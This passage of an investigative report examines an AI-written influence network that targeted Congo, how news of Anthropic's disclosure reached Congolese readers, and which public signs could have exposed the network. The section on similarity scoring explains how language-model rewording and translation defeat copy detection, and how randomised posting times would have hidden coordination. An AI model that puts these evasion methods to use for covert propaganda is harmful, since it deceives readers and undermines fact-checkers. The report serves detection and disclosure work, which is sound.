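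The arbitrator had found no "compelling evidence" that certain payments were bribes. But the case was a civil dispute between business partners, and the arbitrator did not consider the payments that the US Department of Justice had described as bribes and had no power to clear Gertler of corruption in general. The articles exaggerated the arbitrator's finding, much as the LKM network slanted real reporting.

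A few days later, Carbone Beni, a Congolese activist with 155,000 followers, called on X for an end to the sanctions, and 40 accounts that had all been created in February 2025 replied in agreement. The same accounts then attacked Jimmy Kande, who directs the whistleblower organisation PPLAAF. Kande had complained on X of a "digital army" distorting the facts. The LKM network's follower used the same phrase for itself, but nothing is known to connect the two. In an August 2025 press release, PPLAAF (2025) also described attacks on the anti-corruption coalition Congo Is Not for Sale. PPLAAF is not a neutral source, since it was a target of the campaign and had investigated Gertler before, but Global Witness later found the same accounts active.

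Gertler denies wrongdoing. His spokesperson told Global Witness that his team had "not undertaken any media campaign in the DRC regarding this issue" and that the Congolese coverage reflected the views of local media. The spokesperson considered the articles accurate because the arbitrator had found no evidence of corruption. AfricaNewsRDC and Scoop RDC said they were independent. Scoop RDC also passed on an open letter in which signatories from 17 other Congolese outlets called Global Witness's questions an attempt at intimidation. Beni said his views were his own and he could not control who replied to him, and Global Witness found nothing to suggest he had created the accounts. Its evidence points to coordination but does not show who, if anyone, commissioned the campaign.

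The campaign is hard to place on the Breakout Scale for the same reason. If the ten websites picked up the story independently, the campaign reached at least Category Four. If somebody supplied it to them, they were insertion points, and their articles were not a breakout. The difference hardly matters to a reader in Kinshasa, because the claim appeared on a familiar news site either way.

The ten Gertler articles may have reached more people in Congo than the LKM network's 318, because they ran in outlets that already had readers. This is a guess, since nobody has published readership figures for either. The LKM operator had to build an audience, and there was no sign that it had done so when the ban came.

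### Chatbots as a possible route

Even a site with no human visitors can reach people if a chatbot finds it in a web search and uses it in an answer. This is most likely on topics that few reliable sources have covered, which researchers call data voids. In October 2026, the Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* tested how two AI models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, handled such topics. The questions were about contested or false claims from Russian-aligned sites, such as whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye.

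Claude and Mistral each gave 128 answers, and about 70% of each model's answers repeated the claim. Of those, 28% of Claude's and 48% of Mistral's presented it as true. So about a fifth of all Claude's answers and a third of Mistral's presented a contested claim as fact.

The test covered Russian-aligned sites but not the LKM network, so no one has shown that a chatbot ever used an LKM article. The 70% figure also would not apply to most questions about Congo, because the researchers chose topics with little or no mainstream coverage. A chatbot that looks up M23 will find plenty of reporting from established newsrooms. A question about an obscure mineral contract is riskier, because an LKM article might be one of only a few results.

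Blocking known sites would only partly solve the problem. When the Global Disinformation Index gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, they appeared in its search results for 1 of 34 matched answers, compared with 30 without the list. But Claude agreed with the claim in 13 answers with the list and 10 without it, a difference too small to mean much.

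## How news of the exposure reached Congo, and the reaction there

Within three days of Anthropic's report, readers of French could learn that the LKM network had written about Congo. Five weeks later, Global Voices published the first known article about the network that focused on Congo. No public reaction from inside the country had surfaced by early December 2026.

### The first headlines

Anthropic published its report in English on Thursday 10 September, and the material on Congo is hard to find in it. The opening pages describe seven kinds of misuse, with fake dating apps and the surveillance of dissidents as examples. A long chapter on hacking follows, then one on influence operations, which begins with elections in Moldova and Kenya. The LKM case, labelled GTG-54002, is the second of nine in that chapter, and the passage on Congo is about 120 words long.

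Reporters on deadline wrote mainly about spying. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) covered surveillance in Mali, China and Iran and did not mention Congo. It mentioned influence operations only in a closing quotation from Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) led with suspected Russian hackers and with Chinese companies that Anthropic accused of trying to copy Claude. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* had a similar emphasis.

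Al-Monitor's *China, Iran among countries that have used AI to aid spying* (2026) placed the surveillance cases in China, Iran and "west Africa". The next morning, Boursorama's *IA et surveillance* (2026) named the same three places in its headline, and its summary added weapons, dubious biological research and dating scams. "West Africa" meant Mali, so a reader in Kinshasa had no particular reason to open either article. The AFP roundup that Al-Monitor carried on 11 September covered Mali, then drones in Russia and missiles in Yemen, and its fourth heading was "Propaganda in France".

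These choices were defensible, because an editor with room for one African case would sensibly have picked Mali. The Malian system could monitor about 25 million SIM cards, and banning the account did not stop it, because the government ran it locally with other AI models. The LKM network had no known client and hardly any readers, which limited the harm it could do in Congo but also made it a weak news story. The Senegalese site PressAfrik later published a separate article on the Malian case, Traoré's *Mali : Anthropic dénonce l'utilisation de l'IA Claude*.

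### When Congo entered the coverage

RFI covered the report from an African angle, in an article that PressAfrik reposted on 13 September. The article described the Congo case first, giving the main figures, the political line of the network's articles and the attribution to LKM Company in two sentences. It did not name any of the sites. It also left out Anthropic's finding that the content had drawn little real engagement, so a Congolese reader could easily have assumed the campaign had a large audience.

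RFI is a major broadcaster in French-speaking Africa, and its report may well have reached more Congolese people than the Global Voices article did. Bella named Congo the same day, in an article estimated to take one minute to read. A day later, the Palestinian agency Safa covered the African cases in Arabic, under a headline about mass surveillance and political disinformation in Africa, *أنثروبيك: كلود ساهم في المراقبة الجماعية والتضليل السياسي في أفريقيا* (2026).

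Sovon's article for Global Voices followed on 19 October, 39 days after the report.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Main subject | What readers could learn about Congo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 September | Anthropic | Seven kinds of AI misuse | The 318 articles, their political line, the fake followers and the possible clients |
| 10 September | Axios | State surveillance | Nothing |
| 10 September | Reuters | Russian hacking, Chinese copying of Claude | Nothing in the headline or opening |
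| 11 September | Boursorama | Surveillance | Nothing in the headline or summary |
| 11 September | Al-Monitor (AFP) | Selected cases, starting with Mali | Nothing in the first four headings |
| 13 September | PressAfrik (RFI) | African cases | One paragraph with the main figures and the attribution |
| 13 September | Bella | Five African countries | Congo named first |
| 19 October | Global Voices | Congolese journalists' unawareness | The subject of the whole article |

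It took 39 days for someone to treat the network as a Congolese story, though for most of that time the basic facts were available in French to anyone who came across them. The local version of the story also came late in Brazil. Batista presented the network to Brazilian readers as news on 28 September, 18 days after the report and less than a week before Brazil was due to vote.

### Reactions in Congo

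General searches turn up no statement about the network from a Congolese newsroom, fact-checker or public authority up to early December 2026. These searches do not cover what presenters said on the radio or what journalists wrote to each other on WhatsApp, and they can easily miss a short item or a reposted agency story on a Congolese news site.

A firmer answer would require searching the archives of news outlets such as Radio Okapi, Actualite.cd and 7sur7.cd, and of fact-checkers such as Congo Check, Balobaki Check and Eleza Fact. The communications ministry, the media regulator CSAC and the journalists' union UNPC could also have issued statements. No reaction has come to light, but all these sources would need to be checked before concluding that there was none.

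Congolese journalists were discussing AI at the time. On 20 October, the day after Sovon's article, LARSICOM, a media research laboratory in Kinshasa, presented an AI assistant for researchers and journalists, designed for Congolese working conditions. According to Radio Okapi's *Le LARSICOM lance « Lisungi AI »* (2026), the laboratory's president, Pierre N'sana Bitentu, urged journalists to use the tool with rigour and discernment. He appears to be the N'sana who co-wrote the Internews study of election disinformation, so he would be well placed to comment on the LKM network. His appeal, though, concerned journalists' own use of AI.

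The authorities had little to gain from commenting. The articles had typically taken the government's side, and any official who condemned them would have led people to ask who had paid for them. The CSAC was also busy with TikTok. Newsrooms had more current stories to cover. By September 2026 Anthropic had banned the operator, and the only batch of Congolese articles it had dated was a year old, while there was fresh news every day from the war in the east.

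It may also matter that nobody had asked a Congolese outlet to explain itself. Congolese journalists had replied to Global Witness's questions about the Gertler campaign and written a letter of protest. There was no such exchange in the LKM case, since the outlets Anthropic accused were all fake and had no editors to question.

### What a newsroom could do with the disclosure

Anthropic published a sample of the fake outlets, chosen to represent different regions, with the web address and X account of each. In its report, Anthropic describes the full list of domains and accounts as "available separately" but does not say where or to whom.

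A sample is much less useful than a full list to an editor checking whether her newsroom ever relied on one of these sites. Suppose the sample had ten of the 70 sites, and a reporter had once linked to one of the 70 at random. Checking the archive against the sample would have only a one in seven chance of finding the link. A match would prove that the newsroom had used a fake source, but the editor could conclude very little from finding none.

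The missing addresses matter especially to Congolese reporters. Anthropic describes the network's DRC news page as its most popular account in the early weeks but does not name it in the text, so a reporter would have to look for it in the sample or ask for the full list. Anthropic also does not list the 318 articles or their headlines, so the reporter could not look up what the network had written about a given mine or battle.

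The web addresses in the sample are also "defanged", a security term for addresses that have been altered slightly, often with brackets around a dot, so that nobody opens a harmful page by accident. Security specialists know to change them back. Without a line of explanation, a political reporter might paste an altered address into a search box, find nothing, and conclude that the site had left no trace.

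Anthropic hoped its findings would give governments and civil society "a clearer view" of emerging threats. But it offered the LKM indicators "to support action by other industry partners", which suggests social media platforms, web hosts and other AI companies. For the Russian state-media and Iranian cases in the same report, Anthropic wrote that it had shared indicators with industry and research partners. The omission of research partners from the LKM case may just be loose drafting. As worded, however, the LKM disclosure was meant for companies that could remove accounts, and newsrooms got only the information those companies needed.

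### Whether anyone in Congo was told

Anthropic writes in its report's introduction that it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". It does not break this down by country or case, and its account of this case names no Congolese recipient. A Congolese official or organisation may have heard about the network before the public did, but there is no evidence of it. Sovon's headline suggests that no early warning had reached the journalists he had in mind.

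Warning the Congolese government would have been awkward. The articles favoured it, and Anthropic did not know who the clients were, so the warning might have reached the person who had commissioned the work. The French authorities were a more natural choice, because the agency was based in France and the operator had registered the domains from there. Anthropic does not report whether it raised the case with them.

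In the neighbouring Central African Republic, it was outside researchers who alerted the AI companies. All Eyes on Wagner's *The SVR arms Politology with ChatGPT and Claude* (2026), published on 7 July, drew on a Russian influence network's invoices, which included subscriptions to AI services. The group and its partner INPACT passed the information to OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI traced the subscriptions to a cluster of ChatGPT accounts, used mainly to translate and summarise press reviews about the country, and suspended them. Anthropic confirmed receiving the material and later credited the researchers with the tip.

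People outside the AI companies therefore knew that operation well, and had published on it, two months before Anthropic's report. They could explain it to local journalists and correct mistakes in the coverage. Anthropic credits no outside group in the LKM case, so a Congolese reporter had no obvious independent expert to call when the report came out.

### The case for notifying people directly

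The best-developed argument for notification comes from a commentary about a different group of people, exiles and members of diaspora communities. *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression* (Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen, 2026), dated 12 October, discusses how governments harass and surveil dissidents across borders, and examines the surveillance cases in Anthropic's report. Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen work at the Citizen Lab, a Canadian research group that investigates digital spying.

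The commentary starts from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which require companies to address human rights harms they are involved in. Google and Apple already warn people whom state-backed attackers have targeted, but those people are their own users, so the companies know how to contact them. A dissident whom an intelligence officer profiles with Claude may never have had a Claude account. The commentary therefore recommends notifying whole communities, in formats and languages they can understand. The anoni.net community (2026) summarised these proposals in *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* and had found no public response to them from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind or xAI by 8 November.

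None of this was written with the LKM network in mind. Pundyk and colleagues want companies to treat transnational repression as a separate category from influence operations, so applying their proposal to Congo is an analogy they do not make. Parts of the proposal fit the Congolese case well. The network's intended readers were not necessarily Claude users either, and a 154-page report in English is a poor way to inform people in Kinshasa or Bukavu.

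The analogy is weaker on urgency. An exile who learns that a government is watching her can change her phone and warn her contacts, which may keep someone out of prison. Someone who once read a slanted article about a mineral deal has much less at stake and can do less about it.

It is also harder to decide whom to notify. The Chinese state-sponsored hacking campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 targeted roughly thirty organisations, few enough to contact individually, whereas nobody has a list of the LKM network's readers. The closest to individual victims may be the real journalists whose articles the network rewrote and published under invented names. Anthropic could presumably identify some of them, because the operator had to give Claude the original text or at least point to it. If any worked for Congolese outlets, they had good reason to want to know, and emailing them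 would have taken little effort.

Fact-checkers are the other obvious recipients. Anthropic could have sent two or three Congolese organisations the full list of sites, with a page of explanation in French, on the day it published the report. They could then have checked whether the network's articles had circulated in Congo, which they are better placed to judge than a company in San Francisco.

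### The risk of giving the network an audience

Journalists could reasonably have said less about the network. Hardly anyone seems to have read its articles on Congo, and a prominent story that named the sites and quoted their claims would have led curious people to them, some of whom would have agreed with what they read. The publicity could also help the agency selling the influence, which might welcome being described as active on six continents.

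In a country at war, the exposure could also be used politically. M23's supporters could cite the network as proof that Kinshasa pays for propaganda, although Anthropic found no evidence that any government directed it. Politicians could dismiss a small but genuine news site as another AI fake. No example of either has emerged since September, but an editor would have had good reason to consider both before publishing.

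These objections apply mostly to a certain kind of coverage. A journalist can describe how the network worked and how few people read it without linking to the sites or repeating their claims. A private warning carries even less risk, because a fact-checker who finds that nobody in Congo shared the listed sites can decide not to write anything. The network was also already public by 13 September, when RFI's paragraph was circulating without the finding on low engagement. A Congolese fact-checker with the full list could have supplied that context.

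Anyone giving a private warning has to decide whom to trust. Ten Congolese news sites published the Gertler campaign's claims, whether through carelessness or for other reasons. If Anthropic had sent its list widely and well in advance, it might have reached someone with a reason to delete the evidence. Telling a few established fact-checkers a day or two before publication would have reduced that risk and given them time to save copies of the sites.

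## Which signs of the network were visible, and to whom

Anyone with a browser could have seen most of the signs of the LKM network, but they first needed a reason to suspect at least one site. Each site looked like a small newspaper on its own, and the pattern appeared only when someone compared several sites or accounts. Nobody outside the operation had a list of them. Anthropic had an easier starting point because a single Claude account was writing for all 70 sites.

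### The signs one by one

| Sign | Who could see it | Skill or tool needed |
|---|---|---|
| Bylines of journalists who do not exist | Any reader | Searching for the name elsewhere |
| A matching X account for each site | Any reader, one site at a time | Following links and keeping a list |
| More than 250 commenting accounts, mostly created in June and July 2025 | Any X user for a few accounts, X itself for all of them | Noting the joining date on each profile, or bulk data for hundreds |
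| AI-generated profile photos | Any X user | A practised eye and reverse image search, with uncertain results |
| Near-identical articles within three minutes on 11 September 2025 | Anyone who knew at least two of the sites | Comparing texts and publication times, with a short script for many sites |
| Domains registered within ten weeks | Anyone who had the addresses | WHOIS, the public record of domain registrations |
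| Shared hosting | The hosting company, and often anyone who had one address | Looking up the server's IP address and the other sites on it |
| Shared deployment identifier | Anthropic, probably the hosting company, possibly visitors | Reading a page's code and knowing what to look for |
| Prompts and Claude account records | Anthropic and the operator | Access to Anthropic's internal data |

None of the public signs proves much alone. Many real people joined X in the summer of 2025, and some of them use AI portraits. A reverse image search that finds no other copy of a face is also weak evidence, since an ordinary person's photo may not appear anywhere else. The signs become convincing when they all appear on dozens of accounts that reply to the same posts.

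The deployment identifier is the sign whose visibility is hardest to determine. Some hosts write a code for each deployment into the files that every visitor's browser loads. If LKM's host did this, a visitor could have found the same code on two supposedly unrelated newspapers. Anthropic does not explain whether the identifier was visible this way, but it offered the identifier to other companies as an indicator, so it presumably expected them to be able to match it with something.

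The prompts were private, but they probably left traces in the articles. Someone who collected a few hundred articles might have noticed that they were all about the same length and had three or four internal links each. That would have been a reason to look further, though many honest websites also use rigid templates.

Records of AI use can also come from the customer, such as the invoices that All Eyes on Wagner obtained in the Central African case. But some operators don't use an AI company's service. According to Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets*, the Russian network CopyCop runs its own uncensored models, based on Meta's freely available Llama 3. No AI company can read that network's prompts, so investigators have to rely on the public signs.

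### From one site to seventy

An outsider who doubted one LKM site could have searched for its journalists, found no trace of them, and checked the domain's registration date. Next, the outsider could have found the server's IP address and listed the other sites on it. Cheap hosting often puts thousands of unrelated websites on one address, so linking the suspicious sites would also have required a rarer shared feature, such as a page template, an advertising account or the deployment identifier.

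Investigators examined other fake outlets in this way at about the same time. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, used IP addresses and registration records to examine 139 fake French news sites with ties to the Kremlin. It found that they were created between February and August 2025, when the LKM sites also launched. The 139 sites either disclosed no owner or named an invented company.

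Collecting the articles can be easy as well. For *Fake Cameroonian news sites spread pro-Russia, anti-France content* (2024), the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of an American think tank, downloaded 37,918 articles from one outlet through a public interface that the website software WordPress provides. DFRLab attributed the outlet to CSS Engineering, a Cameroonian business, and found that the company had created other fake news projects.

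DFRLab's *Online network with French ties promotes election interference claims in Romania* (2025) linked fifteen websites to DirectWay, a firm based in France that had also targeted Africa and Asia. DirectWay has no known connection to LKM Company, but the case shows that outsiders could trace a group of news sites to a French business without seeing anyone's AI prompts.

These investigators had better starting points than anyone had with LKM. The Romanian sites amplified a candidate's claims of victory in a closely watched presidential election. Before NewsGuard examined the 139 sites, it had found that five false stories about France from the same Russian operation, Storm-1516, had drawn 55.8 million views. The LKM articles drew no comparable attention that might have led an investigator to the first site.

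### Three minutes on 11 September 2025

The clearest public sign appeared on a Thursday, when several of the network's sites published almost identical articles about the Congo-Rwanda conflict within three minutes of each other. Anthropic does not say how many sites took part.

Coincidence is a poor explanation for the timing. If three unrelated sites each published one article on the subject at a random moment in the same day, which has 1,440 minutes, the chance that all three would appear within three minutes of each other would be about 3 × (3 ÷ 1,440)², or one in 77,000.

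Dozens of honest sites may also post the same text at almost the same time when a news agency sends out a dispatch or a press release has a fixed publication time. A reporter who noticed the articles would have had to rule out such a common source. The bylines would have helped, because a newspaper that runs agency copy usually credits the agency, whereas the LKM sites signed their articles with the names of invented staff.

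The reporter would have needed to see two of the articles to notice anything. A free news alert could have turned them up if Google had indexed the sites. Jean-Marc Manach, a French investigative journalist, began his research this way in early 2024, when Google Alerts sent him to news sites he had never heard of. He then discovered that the sites' journalists did not exist (Jordaan, 2026, *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites*).

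The operator could also have easily avoided leaving this sign by making the software wait a random number of hours before each article, as a more careful operator would have done.

### Measuring how similar two articles are

Investigators who have thousands of articles can't read them all in pairs, so they let a program compare the wording. A common method cuts each text into overlapping sequences of three words and counts how many sequences the texts share. The Jaccard similarity is the number of shared sequences divided by the number of different sequences in the two texts together:

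J = shared sequences ÷ all different sequences

It is 1 for identical texts and 0 for texts with no three-word sequence in common. Take two invented sentences:

- "The minister praised the new mining deal on Thursday"
- "The minister praised the new mining deal in Kinshasa"

The first sentence contains seven three-word sequences, *the minister praised*, *minister praised the*, *praised the new*, *the new mining*, *new mining deal*, *mining deal on* and *deal on Thursday*. The second contains the same first five, followed by *mining deal in* and *deal in Kinshasa*. The two sentences share five of nine different sequences, so J = 5 ÷ 9, or about 0.56.

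A language model can easily lower this score while keeping the message:

| Sentence compared with "The minister praised the new mining deal on Thursday" | Shared | All different | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The minister praised the new mining deal in Kinshasa" | 5 | 9 | 0.56 |
| "The minister welcomed the new mining deal in Kinshasa" | 2 | 12 | 0.17 |
| "A new agreement on mining won the minister's praise" | 0 | 14 | 0 |

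The effect is larger in short sentences, but it is also strong in full articles. If a rewrite replaces one word in five at random, all three words of a three-word sequence remain about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), and the score falls to about 0.34. Translation brings the score close to zero, and the LKM network published in about 20 languages.

Plain copying is much easier to catch. If two of the copied Gertler articles that openDemocracy described were 400 words long and differed only in their first 40, they would score about 0.82. A reader who had both articles could spot the copying without a program.

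This method may have been able to detect the articles of 11 September, since Anthropic describes them as nearly identical even though the operator had changed their tone for different regions. Anthropic published neither the texts nor a similarity score. For the rest of the output, an investigator would probably have done better with software that compares meaning, which can match a paraphrase or a translation with its source but also matches honest reports of the same event.

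The difficulty would have been knowing which 70 websites to download. An ordinary laptop can compare all 8,913 articles with each other, which takes about 40 million comparisons.

### What rewriting leaves behind

Outside researchers have already detected a network that used AI to vary its wording, on the other side of the same conflict. In 2024 Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub identified at least 464 accounts that supported Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame. They had posted more than 650,000 messages on X since January of that year, most often about the war in eastern Congo. Morgan Wack, a political scientist at the hub, explained in allAfrica (2024) that researchers had found most earlier networks through text that many accounts copied word for word. The pro-Kagame accounts rarely copied text this way, because they used ChatGPT to write similar but not identical messages.

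Regular posting patterns and careless mistakes exposed the accounts, some of which posted their propaganda together with the instructions for writing it. The LKM operator was less likely to make that mistake because Claude's answers had a fixed format. The LKM network also published much less, with fewer than 9,000 articles.

Rewritten articles tend to keep quotations, so a reporter who searches for an unusual quotation from a suspicious article may find the real journalist's original. Comparing the two shows what the rewrite left out or added. This takes a few minutes, requires no special software, and works even if the reporter knows of only one fake site.

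However well a model rephrases an article, the site stays on the same server, its domain keeps its registration date, and the account that shares the article keeps its joining date. For a network of this kind, these traces are probably more useful to an investigator than anything in the text.

### Why checking one article is not enough

Fact-checkers normally judge individual claims. An article about a mineral deal could correctly report that the minister welcomed it, give the right value for the investment and quote a hopeful mine worker, but leave out Rwanda's objections and the fact that rebels hold the mine. Every sentence would pass a fact-check, and an honest reporter with a tight deadline or a short word limit might have left out the same things.

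The slant shows up over many articles, since a newspaper may omit Rwanda's side once as an editorial choice, but a group of sites that omits it every week has a political line. That line doesn't prove deception, because real newspapers also support governments, and treating every pro-government site in Congo as suspect would mean accusing many genuine ones. The LKM sites were deceptive because their newsrooms were fake and their operator was hidden, which a reporter can discover only by investigating the publisher.

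Finding a false claim would not necessarily have exposed the network either. A fact-checker could have debunked the claim and named the site without learning about the other 69 sites. To find them, someone has to ask who published the article and what else that person runs.

### Recognising AI-written news sites

Manach, who works for the French technology news site Next, has built the largest known list of French-language news sites written by AI. It had about 75 entries in May 2024 and 1,000 in February 2025. By July 2025 it had more than 4,000 (Waugh, 2025, *Journalist says 4,000 fake AI news websites created to game Google algorithms*). A year later Jordaan put the number at more than 15,000, plus about 1,500 sites in English.

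Most of these sites exist to make money from advertising. Search-ranking specialists launched most of them, and fewer than 300 publishers run more than three quarters of them. About 100 publishers run more than 20 sites each, and a few run over 10,000. A French advertising agency with 70 AI-written sites was therefore not unusual. An investigator who found the LKM network could easily have taken it for another attempt to earn money from Google, especially because its articles were designed to rank well.

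The commercial sites have found real readers. The audience-measurement company Médiamétrie, the French publishers' group GESTE and Next track 232 of them. In April 2026 those sites had 23 million visitors, nearly 40% of the French population, and more than 60% of the traffic came from Google, according to GESTE's *Les sites d'information générés par l'IA poursuivent leur progression* (2026). The sample consists of sites that Google's news feed Discover or Microsoft's portal MSN had already recommended, so it is weak evidence about obscure ones. But the figures show that using AI did not make the LKM network's low engagement inevitable.

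Manach looks more at information about a site than at its text. He checks whether each author exists and how much they publish, who is listed as publisher in the legal notice, and which other domains share an owner or an advertising account. He considers style, such as heavy formatting and question-and-answer sections, only after these checks.

His first check would have failed on the LKM sites, which averaged less than one article a day each. He has seen a single supposed journalist publish 500 in a day. Searching for real authors would have worked much better. Anthropic does not mention what the sites' legal notices said or whether they carried advertising, so it is unclear how much the other checks would have helped.

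Manach has never used automatic AI-text detectors, because he thinks they produce too many false positives and false negatives. Jordaan does not give error rates. A Congolese newsroom would need error rates measured on French-language news, ideally including articles by Congolese journalists, because a detector that works well on English essays may do much worse on a French agency report.

Even a fairly accurate detector can mislead an editor when most of the articles it tests are written by people. Suppose a detector flags 90% of AI-written articles and 5% of human-written ones (both rates are invented). If an editor runs it on 1,000 articles, 40 of them written by AI, it flags 36 of the AI articles and 48 of the 960 human ones, so more than half of the flagged articles were written by people.

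Testing many articles from one site is more reliable. At the same rates, the detector would flag about 18 of 20 articles from an AI-written site and about one of 20 from a human newsroom, assuming its errors are independent. If a newspaper's house style resembles AI writing, the detector may wrongly flag all 20.

AI use is also a poor test of whether a newsroom is fake. According to Manach, two of the biggest French news publishers rely heavily on generative AI, and a Congolese newspaper that uses a chatbot to polish its French could trigger a detector too. A fake outlet can hire a person to write its articles instead of using AI.

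Next offers a free browser extension that warns users when they open a site on its list. Users mostly praise it in reviews on Mozilla's *Alerte sur les sites GenAI* page, but they mention false positives. They can report these errors as well as suspicious sites. A reporter in Kinshasa could use the extension too, but a warning only shows that Next considers the site AI-written, not whether it is part of a political campaign or has a client behind it.

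Monitoring of AI-written news sites is thinner outside the major languages. Jordaan reports that NewsGuard has identified 3,749 such sites in 16 languages, which include French but none of Congo's four national languages.

### Whether anyone had found the sites earlier

No evidence has emerged that anyone outside Anthropic identified the LKM network before September 2026. Anthropic says that each case in its chapter on influence operations explains who else contributed, and it credits nobody else for this one. Searches for the company's name and the subject find no earlier exposure.

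Searching for the sites by name would be a better test, but Anthropic made this harder than necessary by showing the sample of fake outlets only as an image on its web page. A reporter who searches for a suspicious site by name may therefore never find the report that exposed it.

Specialists on the region do not seem to have published anything about the network either. DFRLab exposed fake Facebook pages that promoted a Congolese politician in August 2020, but in June 2026 the newest item on its Congo page was from July 2024 and concerned pro-Kremlin YouTube channels. This is weak evidence, since the page may not list all of the lab's work on the country. The Global Voices headline that Tolerance.ca reprinted also suggests a lack of coverage, but only by journalists in the DRC.

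X or the hosting company may have noticed signs of the network without saying so publicly. X can normally see which accounts log in from the same address or device, so it was better placed than any newsroom to link the 250 commenting accounts to each other.

Somebody may also have spotted one of the sites without realising that it belonged to a network. Manach's list is the most likely place to find such a site, because it covers thousands of French-language sites and the LKM operator had registered its domains from France. Next could check in minutes by comparing its list with Anthropic's full list of domains, but neither Next nor Anthropic has published a comparison.

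## What Congolese and other African newsrooms are able to detect

Congolese fact-checkers regularly show that a viral picture is fake or a rumour untrue. Some of the same skills would help expose a network like LKM's, but the fact-checkers would need a first lead and weeks to follow it up. Several investigators elsewhere in Africa have had both a lead and the time to pursue it.

### Who checks facts in Congo

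Congo Check began in 2018, when elections were approaching and people were sharing old photos from other countries as pictures of massacres around the eastern town of Beni. Bigot (2022), in *Congo Check*, assessed the organisation for the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), which certifies fact-checkers worldwide. Congo Check then had 24 freelancers who worked in French and published about 80 articles a month from its head office in Goma. That is between three and four articles each, so most of them probably worked part-time. Congo Check told the IFCN that it could pay them, rather than rely on volunteers, because Facebook funded it as an outside fact-checker.

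Those figures are four years old. The International Fact-Checking Network's *Congo Check* (2023) gives 19 January 2024 as the expiry date of the organisation's certification, and a copy from that July still showed the badge as expired. Congo Check was still operating in September 2024, when it issued an ethics charter. The charter's letterhead lists the Central African Republic and the Republic of Congo as well as the DRC (Congo Check, 2024). M23 took Goma a few months later, and it is unclear how many of the 24 freelancers still work for the organisation.

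Studio Hirondelle-DRC, Fondation Hirondelle's production studio in the country, has worked mainly on fact-checking and media literacy since January 2024. It makes three and a half hours of radio a week in French and the four national languages, which 88 partner stations broadcast. According to Fondation Hirondelle's *Studio Hirondelle-DRC* (2026), the studio trained 759 people in 2025, and its funders include the European Union and Switzerland. The project sheet puts the annual budget at 500,000 Swiss francs, while the French edition, Fondation Hirondelle (2026), gives a financial volume of about 1.5 million for 2025. The two figures may count different things. The money also pays for debates, magazines and training, so only part of it goes to fact-checking.

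The studio is also the Congolese organisation with the most visible plans for monitoring. Its staff learned to analyse disinformation on social media in 2025, and in 2026 it began using digital tools to track false information and hate speech online. It also tested AI for detecting hate speech on community radio in Goma and Bukavu, and plans to extend this to 100 stations. Spending money on radio monitoring is sensible because 59% of Africans get news from radio at least a few times a week, according to *Africa’s dominant news source is underprepared for AI disinformation* (Ohamadike, 2026). But radio monitoring would not have detected the LKM network.

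Balobaki Check, founded in 2022, does fact-checking, training and media literacy work. Its founder, Ange Adihe Kasongo, checked facts in the DRC for the news agency AFP in 2019 and 2020, according to the International Journalism Festival's *Ange Adihe Kasongo*. Balobaki works largely through WhatsApp. It produced a newsletter with Internews, titled in Lingala and Swahili, that 90 journalists and members of civil society groups forwarded to more than 500 WhatsApp groups. Kasongo cited a 2021 survey in which the average Congolese internet user belonged to ten WhatsApp groups. These contacts are useful for learning what people are sharing, and a newsroom without them would find it hard to build them quickly.

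Radio Okapi has a regular verification programme, *Les faits sont sacrés* ("Facts are sacred"). In July 2026, its *Ces images de prétendus soldats français capturés à l’EST de la RDC* (2026) covered AI-generated pictures of French soldiers supposedly captured in the east. In October, *FAUX : Robert Kidiaba n’a pas démissionné de son poste d’entraîneur* (2026) responded to a Facebook post claiming that the national football team's goalkeeping coach had resigned. It noted that he had been on the bench that same day and had celebrated a goal in the 64th minute. Three days later, *Faux : Le BC Génération Espoir de Lubumbashi n’est pas bloqué* (2026) reported a club president's denial of a rumour that his Lubumbashi sports team was stranded in Kinshasa without money.

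These are typical subjects for a fact-checker with a general audience. Each claim was already circulating on social media, and the team could settle it with one or two pieces of evidence.

### The photo of a cyclist on a truck

On 12 and 13 July 2026, a photo circulated on Facebook that seemed to show the Congolese cyclist Miguel Masaisai sitting on a truck. Masaisai was riding for a campaign called Pedals for Peace, and several posts insinuated that he was not really cycling the route. The headline of Radio Okapi's *Pedals for peace* (2026) describes the photo as manipulated with AI.

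The team started with a photo that was already popular and could damage a real person's reputation. It analysed the image and published the result as a radio episode, with a short written summary on 20 July. The recording's file name contains the date 14 July, so the team may well have finished within two days of the photo's spread. The details of the analysis are in the broadcast, not the summary, but other recent checks show how this kind of work is usually done.

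Newsrooms usually start with a reverse image search for an earlier version of the picture. For a photo of the transport minister holding a piece of meat from a stranded whale, the search turned up the original, which a photographer had taken during the minister's visit to the beach. The team then phoned the provincial head of the nature conservation agency, who confirmed in Radio Okapi's *Moanda : la baleine a n’a pas été dépiécé* (2026) that workers had buried the whale whole. In Radio Okapi's *Bill Gates n’a pas participé à une rencontre avec Joseph Kabila* (2026), the same method turned up a photo of Gates with President Kagame of Rwanda, to which someone had added the former Congolese president. That check appeared eight days after the fake went viral.

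An AI picture made from scratch has no original to find, so fact-checkers have to look for flaws. PesaCheck, an African fact-checking organisation, examined a picture of Kagame in an M23 uniform. Its reasoning is reproduced in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm involving AI. PesaCheck searched for the picture with Google Lens, TinEye and Bing and found several similar ones, but none from a credible news outlet. The badge did not match Rwandan military insignia, and the "M23" lettering did not follow the folds of the cloth. The face looked polished and the eyes disoriented. PesaCheck concluded only that AI might have generated the picture. This caution was appropriate, because image generators make fewer of these mistakes every year.

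Some of this would carry over to the LKM sites:

| Skill | What it could do against the LKM network |
|---|---|
| Reverse image search | Find stolen photos on profiles and in articles, but not newly generated faces |
| Looking for visual flaws | Raise doubts about a profile photo, though real people use AI portraits too |
| Telephoning the person concerned | Discover that a newspaper has no staff, once somebody suspects it |
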